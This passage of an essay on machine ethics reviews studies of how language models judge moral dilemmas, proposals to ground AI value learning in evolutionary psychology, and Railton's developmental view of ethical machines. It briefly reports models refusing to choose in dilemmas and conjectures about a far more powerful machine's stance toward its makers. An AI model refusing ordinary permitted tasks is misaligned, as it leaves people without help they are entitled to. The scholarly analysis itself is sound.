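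This makes it risky to describe such models as having moral views. If a researcher had asked only whether Ana should report the mistake, the "no" might have looked like loyalty. Gawronski similarly found that people's apparent aversion to harm was partly reluctance to act. The models may have learned their reluctance in training, if raters punish harmful advice more than a failure to help, but researchers can't tell from the models' answers alone.

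In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) asked models to choose between two cases and found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models don't hold up.

Even steady agreement with people may not be a good sign. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (May 2025) compared 52 models with people on nine preferences from the Moral Machine, and the larger models were relatively close to the people. But one of the nine is for saving people of high status over people of low status. To the extent that people have this preference, a model scores better by sharing it. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems. They want standard tests to examine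 how and why a model decides as well as what it decides.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies, with the original wording. Its subtitle describes the resulting patterns as "context-sensitive" and "beyond utilitarian bias". Sometimes a model refused to choose, saying it had no moral preferences, and the researchers then told it to pick an option. Such an answer is poor evidence of what the model would advise if it were not told to choose. Results like these also go out of date quickly. Newer models have replaced all four of the models in Cheung's study, so its figures are little evidence of how the models in use in late 2026 behave.

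### Copying what evolution gave people

A machine that learns human values has to start with some assumptions, and the better they are, the fewer examples it needs. Sarma and Hay suggest starting with something like the emotions that people share with other mammals, such as attachment, playfulness, anxiety and anger, which the machine would then refine by studying people. In their view, human values consist of these emotions, human intelligence, and thousands of years of culture. Their plan would build in the social instincts Darwin described. It would also build in territoriality unless the designers left it out, in which case they would be choosing among instincts by some other standard.

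*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post from 2025 or earlier, proposes defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that evolution has given us, including the moral intuitions that let people live in groups. A machine would learn these values by doing science, without first settling any question in moral philosophy. The post offers this as an alternative to an older proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a machine to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It objects that nobody knows whether Yudkowsky's process would arrive at a single answer.

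These intuitions don't rank every outcome. They imply that killing everyone is wrong and that fairness is good, but they don't settle how much freedom to give up for social harmony. Many utility functions would therefore be compatible with them, and the author accepts that societies may choose differently.

In the comments, one reader objected that human values conflict, so they can't be the same thing as what is good, and that they include ambition and a desire for dominance, which would be dangerous in a powerful machine. The author answered that he meant only the values nearly everyone shares. The reader replied that evolution favours concern for one's own tribe, while concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. The author responded that in a world of trade and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one's tribe.

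That answer concedes a lot, because evolution didn't make people regard the species as their tribe, and the machine would have to learn that view from an argument about present conditions. Another reader pointed out that the proposal still needs something like Yudkowsky's idealised reflection to deal with situations our ancestors never faced. The author agreed and said the willingness to revise our values is itself a human value.

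*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) considers how arguments like Street's bear on such projects. If natural selection shaped our values without regard to moral truth, a machine that learned them perfectly might also learn our moral mistakes. The forum post avoids this problem because it explicitly doesn't claim that any values are true. But a machine could therefore use its definition to learn only what people value, not whether they should keep valuing it.

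### Bringing up a machine

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) doubts that designers should program principles into machines or make them conform to people's preferences, because children don't become ethical in either way. Toddlers help strangers without being asked. Three- and four-year-olds in several cultures resist rules they think harmful or unfair, even when an adult in authority sets them. He suggests giving a machine a few starting dispositions, such as curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate until experience gives it reason not to. It would then learn by working with people, as an apprentice does. It wouldn't need human feelings if it could model people's goals and give them weight for their own sake.

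Railton supports his account of moral judgement with informal polls of his students. About 75% say you should not push a man off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley. In a case he calls Beckon, you can save the five only by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley. Between 60% and 70% say you shouldn't, even though you never touch him. In Wave, you wave five people off the track, and a bystander misreads the gesture, steps onto the track and dies. Between 70% and 90% say you should wave.

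Greene's explanation, that people react to physical force, doesn't fit Beckon, which involves none. Railton noticed that his students' answers about trust do fit. Most would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for waving or throwing a switch. He infers that they are partly asking what sort of person would do such a thing. The doctrine of double effect would also separate Beckon from Wave, since only the man in Beckon dies as a means. Railton rejects that explanation because about 80% of his students would send a trolley round a loop where a man's body stops it, although that man also dies as a means.

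Railton's students also considered a self-driving car that can avoid five pedestrians only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger. When he first asked, 35% approved of programming cars to hit the wall. Several years later, 65% did. Railton tentatively suggests that the students had stopped thinking of the car as a person with a character and begun to think about general rules. If he is right, designers can't assume that a verdict about what a person should do applies to a machine. A car trained on verdicts about people might act in ways that the people who gave those verdicts would reject.

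Railton hopes that even highly intelligent machines will see that people are worth more as partners than as servants. That hope depends on people remaining useful to the machines. Hume wrote that if we lived among rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would not be restrained by justice. A machine far more powerful than its makers would be in the same position toward them as we would be toward Hume's creatures, so its concern for them would matter more than its interest in cooperation.

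### What a machine's success would show

If a later system predicted people's moral verdicts perfectly, including those on the secret deposit, that would be some evidence about the origin of moral judgement. Believers in an innate moral grammar say that general learning methods can't find the right rules from the evidence available to a child. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on a thousandth of its examples, but it was built on a language model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it presumably full of praise and blame. A child hears far less language, though she also has a body, a family and people who react to what she does. To challenge the nativists, a machine would have to learn from roughly what a child experiences.

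Reid could cite the machine's success against Hume, since the machine would reach the right verdicts without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. Hume could reply that it only predicts approval, as an anthropologist can learn which foods a tribe finds disgusting without being disgusted. A language model can evidently sound as if it cares, since *A moral Turing test* found that people often couldn't tell a model's moral justifications from a human being's. It also found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written.

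Predicting people's moral verdicts can't show that the verdicts are right either. A machine trained in Aristotle's Athens could have predicted its citizens' verdicts on slavery by approving of it. Kanwal and colleagues argue that if people judge as they do because they have little time and information, a machine that copies their judgements will also copy the effects of those limits. They would rather build machines whose moral reasoning takes in more people and looks further ahead as the machines' capacity grows. Such a machine might disagree with us because it had taken more into account or because it had made a mistake, and we couldn't tell which by counting how often it agreed with us.

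A machine could still help people examine what they believe. It could search millions of moral judgments for pairs that conflict, or invent cases on which people who judge by harm and people who judge by rules would disagree, and do either faster than any philosopher. When it found that someone had condemned a broken promise in one case and excused one in another case just like it, that person would have to decide which judgment to give up.
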